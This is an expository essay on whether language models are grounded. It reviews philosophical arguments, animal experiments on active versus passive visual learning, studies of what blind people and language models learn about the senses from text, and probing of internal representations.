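
Floridi and colleagues extend their conclusion to image models and robots, which they say process digital representations and lack the experiential access that people have. But eyes also turn light into signals before the brain can use it. If a retina's signals count as contact with the world and a camera's don't, the difference must be that humans have experiences. The argument is then about consciousness, and a robot's skill at handling cups would not settle it. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute whether some future sensorimotor system could have genuine grounding.

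Floridi and colleagues also use the framework to explain hallucination. An answer counts as sound only if a well-informed person could draw every claim in it from reliable sources. An Air Canada chatbot failed this standard when it described a refund policy that the airline did not have. A shop's support chatbot that writes correct Python code also fails, because nothing in the shop's documents supports the answer. The standard is useful for judging a customer service system, but it measures agreement with a chosen source and doesn't show whether the system has contact with the world. A model that discovered something new and true would fail too. Floridi and colleagues regard such failures as inevitable for a system without grounding, but people with senses and bodies also make unsupported claims, so a lack of grounding can't be the whole explanation.

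### Grounding in attention heads

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for grounding inside small networks. They trained the networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the networks had to learn the connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

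They then measured how much a note helped the network predict speech. In one test, the note says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network should give "book" a higher probability here than when the note mentions a toy. The measure of grounding is the average difference in surprisal, the same quantity as the loss on a token:

G = average of [−ln p(word | note about something else) + ln p(word | matching note)].

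If the spoken word "book" had a probability of 0.04 after a matching note and 0.01 after the others, G would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Wu and colleagues tested 100 nouns in ten contexts each, with the other 99 nouns as mismatches, and repeated the training five times.

G rose during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer type. It hardly rose in the LSTM, an older type that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. Wu and colleagues also checked whether G depended just on how often a word's two codes had appeared close together. That frequency explained much of the difference in G between words early in training, but less and less later, while G kept growing.

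To find the mechanism, they examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some heads in the middle layers carried information from the word in the note to the position where the network was about to predict the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer network had about seven of these heads in a typical test. Switching them off raised the average surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62. If surprisal is measured with natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right word fell by more than half. Switching off the same number of other heads left the average surprisal at 4.76.

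Removing the heads does specific damage, which is good evidence that they do the connecting. But an adult wrote the notes, so the "environment" in this experiment consists of tokens, and the network learned that one set of tokens predicts another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one can see this version as a study of how symbols become connected to each other.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them, using a vision network trained only on images to supply the input. They created mismatches by using software to repaint the part of the picture that showed the object. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Under a strict definition of the relevant heads, switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off other heads raised it to 7.87.

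Floridi and colleagues object that pixels are representations too, so the model still has no access to the world itself. That objection is weaker here than for the notes, because light from a real object produced the pixels and nobody had to describe it first. The more modest criticism seems right that, although the experiment shows next-token training can connect words with sensory data when a network gets both, it doesn't show that a text-only model has such a connection. The network also never acted on anything, so it could not have learned what a book is for.

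### Something at stake

Some critics would remain unconvinced even by a model with excellent senses. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson belong to the enactivist school, which holds that living things bring meaning into existence by keeping themselves alive. (This is not the Di Paolo who applied active inference to schools.) Thompson's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is just a molecule, and it is food only because the bacterium needs it. The argument has two premises:

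1. Things can mean something to a system only if they can go well or badly for it by its own standard.
2. A language model has no such standard, because developers choose its reward and failure threatens nothing that it needs.

Therefore, nothing means anything to a language model.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, and Clark also stress the body's needs, but mainly as an influence on what an organism learns to predict. Enactivists make the stronger claim that without such needs there is no meaning at all. This claim also differs somewhat from Harnad's problem. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) distinguishes how symbols connect to physical things from the broader question of how anything comes to be about something for the agent itself. Its title implies that this could happen in an artificial agent too.

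The best reply is that a standard of correctness doesn't have to come from needs. The frog's response can be mistaken because of what it was selected for, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training can give a model's states a standard in the same way. An enactivist would answer that this standard belongs to the developers. But the frog didn't choose its standard either, and natural selection didn't produce it for the frog's sake. The frog's survival does depend on meeting its standard, so the disagreement is about whether meaning requires that dependence.

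Suppose engineers build two robots that are identical except that one permanently loses power if it fails at its work. Both learn and pour coffee equally well, and they say the same things about cups. If the enactivists are right, cups may mean something only to the robot that risks losing power, even though both behave the same way. An enactivist could reply that the case is unrealistic because a system with real needs would learn differently. Researchers could test that claim by building the robots.

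People also understand many things that seem to have little to do with bodily needs. Arbib and Cuccio mention the number 23,804,353, which serves no such need. Someone defending the role of needs could reply that the general ability to understand grew out of them. That may be true of humans, but it doesn't follow that every system has to develop the ability that way.

### Whether understanding requires intervention

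The last argument connects meaning with the difference between seeing and doing:

1. A model is about the world, and not just about its data, only if the world can show that it is wrong.
2. Only a system that acts on its expectations can give the world that chance.

Therefore, a system that learns from a fixed record has a model of the record.

In Harnad's account of category learning, a creature learns which mushrooms to eat by trying to sort them and experiencing the consequences. It can learn from descriptions only after it has learned some categories this way.

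But the second premise is too strong. Astronomers can't move the moon, yet an eclipse that comes at the wrong time shows that their model is wrong. Observation can therefore test a model of the world, although it often isn't enough to choose between models that disagree about the effects of actions, as in the two cafés with identical records. Pretraining has a narrower problem, which is that a false sentence many people wrote still counts as the right answer, so the loss doesn't correct the error.

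Language models used as agents do test their expectations. When an agent's repair to a program fails, the error message depends on what the program did, regardless of what people have written about such programs. Floridi and colleagues classify tool results as more content for the model to consult, but this overlooks the difference between reading that a bridge is safe and driving a lorry across it. The stronger objection is that the model's weights stay fixed, so the next user's agent may have to learn the same thing again.

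### Which disputes evidence could settle

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* drops the word "understanding" to avoid verbal disputes. Several disagreements remain without the word, and these are the ones experiments can address. Researchers can measure how few pictures a learner needs before it can match the rest of its vocabulary to things. To test the main worry about vector grounding, they could train a model with raters who share a false belief, then check whether its internal states match that belief or the facts. Experiments could also test whether having needs or the freedom to act changes what a system learns, and whether a model can give good advice in a situation that nobody has described.

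In other cases, two people could agree on every such result and still disagree. Floridi and colleagues could accept that a model's states track Paris perfectly and still deny that those states refer to it, because the model's connection to Paris runs through other people. The same goes for the enactivists and the two robots. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree that behaviour can test, but assumes that deep understanding is human-like by definition. A system that reasoned faultlessly about cups in a non-human way would not qualify, however well it scored on tests.

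Communicative intention falls somewhere in between. If it means a state that represents what the listener believes and guides the choice of words to change that belief, researchers can look for that state inside a model. If it has to be a conscious wish to be understood, they currently have no accepted way to tell whether a model has it.

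## Experiments on animals that see without steering

Experiments can test whether the freedom to act changes what a learner learns. In the best-known attempt, described in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein used kittens to try to separate the effect of seeing the world move from the effect of causing that motion.

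### The carousel

Held and Hein worked with ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in darkness until the kittens were 8 to 12 weeks old, when one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other. Before the pulling began, the remaining two pairs spent a few hours a day in the light, but in holders that stopped them from walking.

Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped drum with a bar that turned on a central post. One kitten walked in a harness at one end of the bar, and the other rode in a small box at the opposite end. The walker's movements also moved the box, so the passenger saw much the same changes in the scene. The passenger could turn its head and move its legs, but its legs had no effect on where it went. Outside these sessions, both kittens stayed in the dark.

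The first test was to lower each kitten towards a surface, since a kitten with normal vision stretches out its forepaws before reaching it. The second was to move an object towards the kitten's face and see whether it blinked. The third was the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers stretched, blinked and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passengers did not stretch or blink, and chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passengers could also stretch out their forepaws for a surface and avoid the deep side.

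In 1970, Hein and two colleagues tested whether the passengers had just become too timid or sluggish to respond. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten then passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, so a general reluctance to move can't explain the result.

### Attention, or a missing connection

Ten pairs is a small sample, but the difference between walkers and passengers was very large. A more serious problem is that other researchers found the result hard to repeat.

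Walk and colleagues suspected in 1988 that the passengers in Held and Hein's experiment had paid less attention. They gave some immobile kittens toy cars to watch as they raced round a track, and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens that had the same amount of light but nothing interesting to look at did not. The cart drivers controlled what they saw, so their result also fits Held and Hein's explanation, but the result from the kittens that watched toy cars is hard for it to explain. The experiment with separate eyes doesn't rule out inattention either, because a kitten that loses interest while riding will have used its second eye only when it was bored.

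Another objection is that all three tests require a movement in response to something seen, so a passenger kitten could fail them even if it saw the drop perfectly well. Held and Hein reported that the passengers' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind. In a later experiment, Hein and Held raised kittens in collars that hid their paws. According to Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, these kittens extended their paws normally towards an approaching surface but could not guide a reach by sight, so their deficit was specific to the movement they had never watched themselves make.

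Different visual abilities can also develop at very different speeds. In *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens*, MacNeill, Myatt and colleagues (2021) kept kittens in the dark for six weeks and then moved them into the light. Within a day, the kittens followed moving targets and struck at them. Yet for the first day or two they could not tell an open door from a closed one by sight, and their vision took about three months to become as sharp as normal. A kitten's performance on one visual test is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another. The carousel experiment is good evidence that kittens need some kind of active experience to guide particular movements by sight, but weak evidence that the passengers could not perceive depth.

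### Mice on a treadmill

Recording from the brain avoids some of this ambiguity, because the animal doesn't have to show what it sees by moving correctly. Attinger, Wang and Keller published a modern version of the carousel in 2017, and *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes it in detail.

The researchers raised mice in darkness from birth. When the mice were about a month old, they had six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor, spread over 12 days. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head held still, surrounded by a screen that showed striped walls. The mice were paired so that both saw the same thing but only the first controlled it. When the first mouse ran, the walls moved backwards on both screens. The second mouse could run freely, but its running did not move the walls.

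Afterwards, the researchers gave every mouse control of its own corridor and recorded from its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. At random moments while the mouse was running, they stopped the walls for one second. This is a mismatch, because a running animal should see the walls go by. They also replayed the corridor, including the stops, and looked at moments when the mouse was standing still. The mouse then saw the same images, but a stop no longer conflicted with its movement.

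| | Mice that had controlled the walls | Mice that had not |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons that responded to a stop during running | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| Average response to the same stop while standing still | Negligible | As large as during running |
| Average response to starting to run | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |
| Average response when the walls started to move in a replay | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |

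The last two rows are the most informative. In the second group, signals about running and about moving walls both reached the visual cortex at about normal strength, but the usual way of combining them had not developed. Neurons in these mice responded when the walls stopped, whether or not the mouse had a reason to expect them to keep moving.

### An efference copy at work

Attinger and his colleagues explain the mismatch response as a subtraction. A signal related to running excites the neuron, and a signal related to the moving walls inhibits it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain running speed excites the neuron by 10 units and the matching wall movement inhibits it by 10, so the two cancel. If the walls stop, the inhibition disappears and 10 units of excitation remain. If the walls slow to half speed, 5 units remain. When the mouse stands still, there is no excitation, so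 stopping the walls has no effect.

The excitatory signal acts as an efference copy, a copy of the command to run. It specifies how the legs will move, but the visual cortex has to predict how the walls will move. How fast they should move at a given running speed depends on the surroundings, so the brain has to learn the conversion. The second group of mice could not learn it, because the walls they saw moved independently of their running.

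The inhibition comes through local cells that contain the hormone somatostatin. The researchers used a drug to keep these cells quieter than usual in some mice and more active in others. If the mismatch response comes from subtraction, it should shrink in both cases, because quiet cells provide little inhibition to remove when the walls stop, and overactive cells keep inhibiting afterwards. The response did shrink in both cases, although the test with overactive cells used only two mice. In other mice, the researchers activated the cells with light only during the one-second mismatch, which abolished the response.

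It is less certain that the excitatory signal is a copy of a motor command. *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits* (Pakan, Francioni and Rochefort, 2018) reviews evidence that arousal and running change activity in the visual cortex in several ways. Running mice are also aroused, so the signal could reflect arousal instead. Attinger reports that the prediction arrives from a secondary motor area, which favours the efference copy. Arousal alone also does not easily explain why the response grows with the gap between running speed and wall speed. Still, a model built from those two speeds accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity, so much of that activity must depend on other factors.

 

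An experiment from the same laboratory shows that the learning depends on the visual cortex itself. Before dark-reared mice first saw light, Widmer and colleagues disabled NMDA receptors, which neurons need for many kinds of learning, in one half of the visual cortex and left the other half as a comparison. After the same training in the corridor, mismatch responses were weaker on the altered side, by about as much as in mice that had never controlled the walls. Disabling the receptors in adult mice with normal experience did not affect these responses. Mice that lost the receptors early were also worse at learning a visuomotor skill later, though this might partly reflect poorer vision, since their neurons also responded less to ordinary moving patterns.

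### How lasting the deficit is

Once the mice in Attinger's second group could control the corridor and live in normal light, the difference between the groups disappeared within about eight days. The researchers also trained other mice, raised in the same two ways, to steer through a virtual space and to report when the walls stopped. Both groups learned the first task in six one-hour sessions and the second in three to five.

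Some of the change came from the first group, whose mismatch responses fell as the mice gained wider experience. Before that, they had known only a simple corridor. As *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* points out, a mouse there can only move forwards or backwards, and the walls always move in the same proportion to its running speed. The large mismatch responses may partly come from overlearning that one rule.

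### Walking, riding and choosing

Held also worked with human adults, who already know how to see. In 1961, he and Bossom gave them prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, but those pushed in a wheelchair did not. Three years later, Held and Mikaelian let people propel the wheelchair themselves, and they still did not adapt. Apparently, controlling the input was not enough here, and the changes in view had to result from walking.

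Other laboratories had mixed results. Several found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people adapted without moving at all. By the late 1970s, the common view was that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

Studies have tried to find out which part of being active helps people learn the layout of a place. In *Active and Passive Spatial Learning in Human Navigation* (2013), Chrastil and Warren had people learn the positions of eight objects in a virtual hedge maze. Some walked, some were pushed in a wheelchair, and some watched a video. Within each group, half chose their own route and half followed a set one. The researchers then removed the maze and asked people to walk straight from one object to where they remembered another being.

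Walking improved people's sense of direction, but choosing the route made no difference. People who rode in the wheelchair did no better than those who watched the video, who were only slightly better than chance. In a second study (2015), Chrastil and Warren tested how well people could find their way through the corridors when some paths were blocked. This time, choosing the route helped the walkers, but the bodily information from walking did not. Whether activity helps, and which kind, therefore depends on what the person has to know afterwards.

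### Recognising movements one has never made

Some theories give action a larger role. Pezzulo and colleagues describe motor simulation, in which the brain reuses the circuits that control its own movements to work out what other people are doing and why. If motor simulation were necessary for understanding actions, people born without arms should have trouble understanding what others do with their hands.

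In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza report eight experiments with people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. These participants recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm actions as well as other people did, though with some variation between individuals. Like the comparison group, they tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, unless the position ahead would have been awkward for an arm. Researchers had taken this effect as a sign of motor simulation.

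A defender of simulation could reply that many people without hands grasp things with their feet, and could use that experience to interpret other people's grasps. But that experience doesn't easily explain how they know which positions are awkward for an elbow. They could have learned that by watching, since they had seen arms all their lives, unlike people born blind, who have to learn about colour without ever seeing it.

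Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), however, later found that people born without upper limbs recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions when the actions were reduced to a few moving dots. There was no such gap with intact images. Experience of making a movement seems to help people recognise it when the visual evidence is poor, but ordinary recognition doesn't require it.

### What carries over to artificial learners

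The carousel passenger had eyes, a body and bodily needs, but it couldn't control what it saw, so it had no chance to learn how walking changes the view. Its failure therefore can't show that a learner needs touch or needs to be alive. The experiments also don't address language, since they tested how animals learn to connect sight with movement.

The passenger kitten also had less information than many artificial learners. It saw the results of the other kitten's steps but didn't receive the commands that produced them, whereas a system trained on recordings of robots can receive both.

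The second mouse in each of Attinger's pairs also differs from a language model in that it acted, and its experience showed that running had no effect on the walls. This was true in the only lit environment it had known, so its visual cortex may have learned something that was correct there but would be wrong later. A language model takes no actions in pretraining, so it gets no such misleading evidence about their effects. A robot trained on recordings in which someone had paired the images with the wrong commands would be a closer match to the mouse.

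The recovery of the kittens and mice suggests that later interaction can make up for an earlier lack of it, at least for simple links between movement and sight. This gives some support for training a model passively first and letting it act afterwards. But the animals' brains were still changing, and Widmer's results suggest that this matters. Their recovery is therefore more like reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, than like using a finished model as an agent.

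*Perception as self-organizing interaction* (Leisman, Roy and Alfasi, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that embodied interaction is necessary for robust perception in both organisms and machines. The mouse experiments support the narrower claim that an animal needs to control what it sees to learn how its own movements will change its view. The people without hands could still recognise hand actions, which is evidence against extending that requirement to everything an observer can learn about action. Artificial learners allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give a passive learner the active learner's commands, or withhold them, while keeping everything else the same.

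## What text conveys about the senses

People who are blind from birth have to learn from others that flamingos are pink, or work it out. In this respect they resemble a language model, but only for sight, because they can still touch, hear, smell and move. A model trained only on text depends on words for everything it learns about any of the senses.

### Elephants with fur

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then compared which animals people had put together. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The second column shows how briefly and consistently sighted people described their piles, with higher numbers for properties that are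 easier to put into words.

| Property | Ease of description | Blind group's average and sighted group's average | One blind person and the sighted group | One sighted person and the sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on colour, which sighted people describe in a word or two, and best on shape, which sighted people found hardest to describe. This is the opposite of what we would expect if blind people mainly remembered descriptions.

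Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Nearly all the blind people in their study knew that pigeons have feathers, but 30 per cent said that elephants have fur and 50 per cent said the same of hippos, as one would expect if they reasoned that mammals are furry. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of reasoning doesn't work for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

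However, a property can be easy to describe but rarely mentioned. Kim and colleagues considered whether people seldom mention the colours of animals, but knew of no evidence that they do. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that what sighted people say does little to help blind people learn these colours. If so, the poor results for colour may reflect what sighted people talk about more than how blind people learn. The mistakes about fur and the giraffe would still be good evidence of inference.

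Blind people's knowledge tends to be weaker on details. Most of the blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted ones consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, the largest differences between blind and sighted people were again for animals. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but about as many for objects they could pick up, so touch probably supplies some information that language doesn't.

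### How colourful a fairy tale book is

Inference works better for manufactured objects, whose colours often have a purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book, which benefits from being colourful, and an instruction manual, which doesn't.

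Blind people's answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Sighted people were more likely to mention books they owned.

Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of each group. When explaining its answer about manuals, it used the phrase "Most I've seen", which makes sense for the people whose writing it learned from but not for the model.

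When the researchers compared only the differences within each pair, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind group (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). They think this suggests that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. But GPT-4's closer match with blind people could also reflect the reliance on language that they share, and 30 pairs are too few to decide between these explanations.

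Models have a clear advantage in memorising arbitrary facts. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Smaller models sometimes say that bananas are green, because writers mention a colour more often when it is unusual, just as they mention spilled cups disproportionately often.

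### Rating words by sense

To compare models with people across many words, researchers use norms, which are large collections of average human ratings. For the Lancaster norms, about 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 English words from 0 to 5 on how much they experience each thing through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands and the mouth. The sixth sense is interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on more general qualities, including how good or bad a thing is, how big it is, how easy it is to imagine, and how exciting it is on a scale from 1 to 9.

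In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave similar instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Each model rated about 4,442 words four times. The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

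| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7 scales) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions (5 scales) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of ratings, using representational similarity analysis. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people's ratings as a whole place pasta closer to noodles. The method measures the distance between every pair of words in a person's ratings and in a model's, then correlates the two sets of distances. The OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on general qualities, but much worse on actions. The Google models did much worse on both the senses and actions, with no significant difference between the two. The claim that models know least about movement therefore rests mainly on the OpenAI results in this analysis.

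Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might have trouble with actions. People may write about their movements less than about what they see, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. Developers could solve the problem with better text if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. The ratings don't show which is right.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that models could predict many human judgments about sensations. But GPT-4's answers depended partly on the language of the question. It sorted the same numerical colour codes into different categories when asked in English and in Russian.

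### Adding pictures

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. The researchers therefore checked whether the newer models had improved most on scales related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The related scales included touch and how easy a thing is to imagine, so images may help with more than sight.

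This evidence is indirect, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and Xu and colleagues had only 18 scales to compare. It is also unclear what GPT-4 was trained on. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that it closely matched people's associations between concepts and 71 colours, and they too describe it as trained on more than text. If the version that Hauptman and colleagues tested had learned from images, its answers about fairy tale books would not show what text alone can teach.

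### Newer models

The models in Xu's study are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It used a different set of norms, made up of people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion, social life and quantities. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable correlation was estimated at 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

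We can't tell from this how much models have improved on the Lancaster ratings, because the scales differ and the average combines sensory scales with others. Two small open models in the study, the 4 and 12 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, still did much worse on the sensory scales than on most others.

The models did far worse when Chlapanis and colleagues gave them abstract words, such as "justice", and asked for whatever came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four types, including sensory or motor content, emotions and internal states, and verbal associations, and compared how often people and models gave each type for each word. No model had an average correlation above 0.37 with people, against an estimated limit of 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. A second experiment, with different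 words and categories, gave a similar result.

Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text or larger models would close this gap. But the gap may not show missing knowledge, since the models could rate emotion and sensation fairly well when asked directly. Developers also train chatbots to give helpful answers, which may make them more likely to offer a definition than a memory of feeling wronged. In the first experiment, people responded to German words while the models saw English translations, but this can't fully explain the gap because it also appeared in the second experiment.

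Similarly, blind people can know a fact but make little use of it. In a study that Kim and colleagues describe, some blind participants knew that bananas are yellow but, unlike sighted people, gave colour little weight when they judged which things were similar.

### Predicting ratings from word statistics

A simpler method is to look for sensory information in word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words according to how people use them in text. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for Chinese words on the same 11 senses and body parts as the Lancaster norms. They tried to predict the ratings for 2,859 of the words from embeddings. They fitted a formula to nine tenths of these words, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this until every word had a prediction.

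The correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. For "breakfast", the formula predicted a vision rating of 3.3, close to the human average of 3.6, but a taste rating of 3.0, where people gave 4.5. The formula also reproduced much of the overall pattern, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of distances.

Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) did something similar in *Words that make SENSE*, using 34,110 entries from the Lancaster norms, and seemed to get the opposite result. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for vision and hearing, so they concluded that text captures taste and smell well.

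This is probably because most words have almost nothing to do with taste. In the Chinese study, more than 80 per cent of the words were rated below 1 for taste, and the same was true of smell. A program that gave every word a low taste rating would usually be nearly right, but it couldn't tell which of two foods tastes stronger. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that text conveys much about taste. Chen and colleagues add that the skewed ratings also make high correlations harder to achieve, so their figure of 0.39 may understate what text conveys.

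Across all 11 scales, Gupta and colleagues' predictions had an average squared error of about 0.016, compared with 0.028 for a program that gave every word the average rating. On the original scale from 0 to 5, the typical errors are about 0.6 and 0.8.

They also published correlations for individual senses, but for invented words such as "crilollering". They asked 281 students which of these words best suited each sense or body part, and compared the choices with their program's predictions. The correlation was 0.73 for interoception, 0.69 for hearing, 0.57 for the torso, 0.56 for vision, 0.54 for taste and 0.43 for hands and arms. It was not statistically significant for smell, touch, the feet, the head or the mouth. The words have no meaning, so these results show which sensations a word's form suggests, not what text conveys about real things.

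Both studies show that embeddings contain information about the senses, but they needed human ratings to fit the formulas that extract it. A language model that answers a question directly has no such ratings to draw on, unless the published norms were in its training data. Chen and colleagues used simple embeddings partly to avoid the risk that a model had already been trained on the norms.

### Whether text and images converge

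If text contains so much information about appearance, models trained on text and models trained on images might end up organising things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp defend a more cautious version, the representational alignment hypothesis, and draw on the word and picture matching experiments described in the discussion of Harnad's dictionary.

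One way to measure convergence is to analyze distances, as Xu and colleagues did. Suppose a text model gives "cup" and "bowl" a similarity of 0.8, "bowl" and "horse" 0.2, and "cup" and "horse" 0.1. If an image model gives pictures of the same things similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the numbers differ but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Another way is to look for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that aligns one model's embeddings with the other's. This can work because the direction of a single embedding is arbitrary, and the information lies in its relations to other embeddings.

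The strength of the evidence varies considerably. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp review, Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgments by asking people, a text model and a model that also handled images to pick the odd one out of several objects. Both models' judgments implied an organisation of 1,854 objects that closely resembled the human one. In another, He and colleagues compared word embeddings with the brain activity of people listening to stories, and found average correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.09.

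A high correlation can hide missing detail. The blind and sighted groups in Kim's study correlated at 0.81 on shape, largely because both separated birds, sea animals and land mammals. Within the land mammals, only the sighted group separated gorillas and bears from pigs and sheep. Two models could similarly agree closely on broad categories while one lacked most of the visual detail.

Ramidi and Scharp reject the Platonic view that the shared pattern reveals a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that the pattern may depend on how human brains process information, as well as on training methods and life on Earth. Writers and photographers both choose what is worth recording, so models that learn from their work could show the same pattern because that work reflects a human point of view. That point of view may still be useful for a model that has to deal with people and their belongings.

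### Knowing about a movement and making it

A rating can show that a model has information about a sensation or movement, but not that it could use the information to move. A high hand rating for "cup" means that people use their hands with cups. It doesn't specify how far to open the fingers or what to do when the cup turns out to be empty.

Models can also answer more specific questions about action. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, asked people which of 24 objects allowed each of 14 actions, such as grasping, throwing and sitting. The answers changed abruptly at an object size of about a metre, roughly the size of a human body. People mostly judged smaller objects suitable for handling and larger ones for sitting or standing on. When they imagined being as small as a cat, the boundary moved to smaller objects.

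When given the names of the objects instead of pictures, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a boundary in the same place, but it was weaker, and only GPT-4's was statistically significant. The older models BERT and GPT-2 had no such boundary. Text can therefore convey affordances, at least in the sense of which objects suit a human body for which actions.

Controlling a movement also requires learning how an action relates to its result, such as how the force of a grip affects a cup. Like the mice that had never controlled their virtual corridor, a language model may not have learned this even if it correctly classes a cup as graspable. Text could in principle describe that relation with measurements and equations, but people rarely describe ordinary reaching that way.

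*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites brain studies suggesting that blind and sighted people share a form of colour knowledge derived from language, and that people who have seen colours also have a sensory form. Word ratings alone may not show whether someone has the sensory form.

Poor ratings don't show that a system can't act, either. A robot could learn to pour coffee without learning any words, and it would then be unable to rate the word "cup".

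## What sequence models represent inside

A model's answers are indirect evidence of what it has learned, because the model may contain information it doesn't use when answering. Researchers can also examine its internal activity. Much of this work uses small networks trained on games, street routes or orbits, where researchers know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

### Reading a network and editing it

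A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input a network's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes each token. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that predicts moves in a board game represents the current state of the board. She runs the network on many games and records its activations and the true contents of each square. She then trains the probe to predict the contents from the activations and tests it on new games.

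Even an accurate probe can be misleading. The probe, rather than the network, may be working out the board position from a list of moves that the activations preserve. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which also preserves some information about the moves. The trained network may also contain the board position without using it. Similarly, a warm bonnet shows that a car was driven recently, but cooling the bonnet would not change how the car drives.

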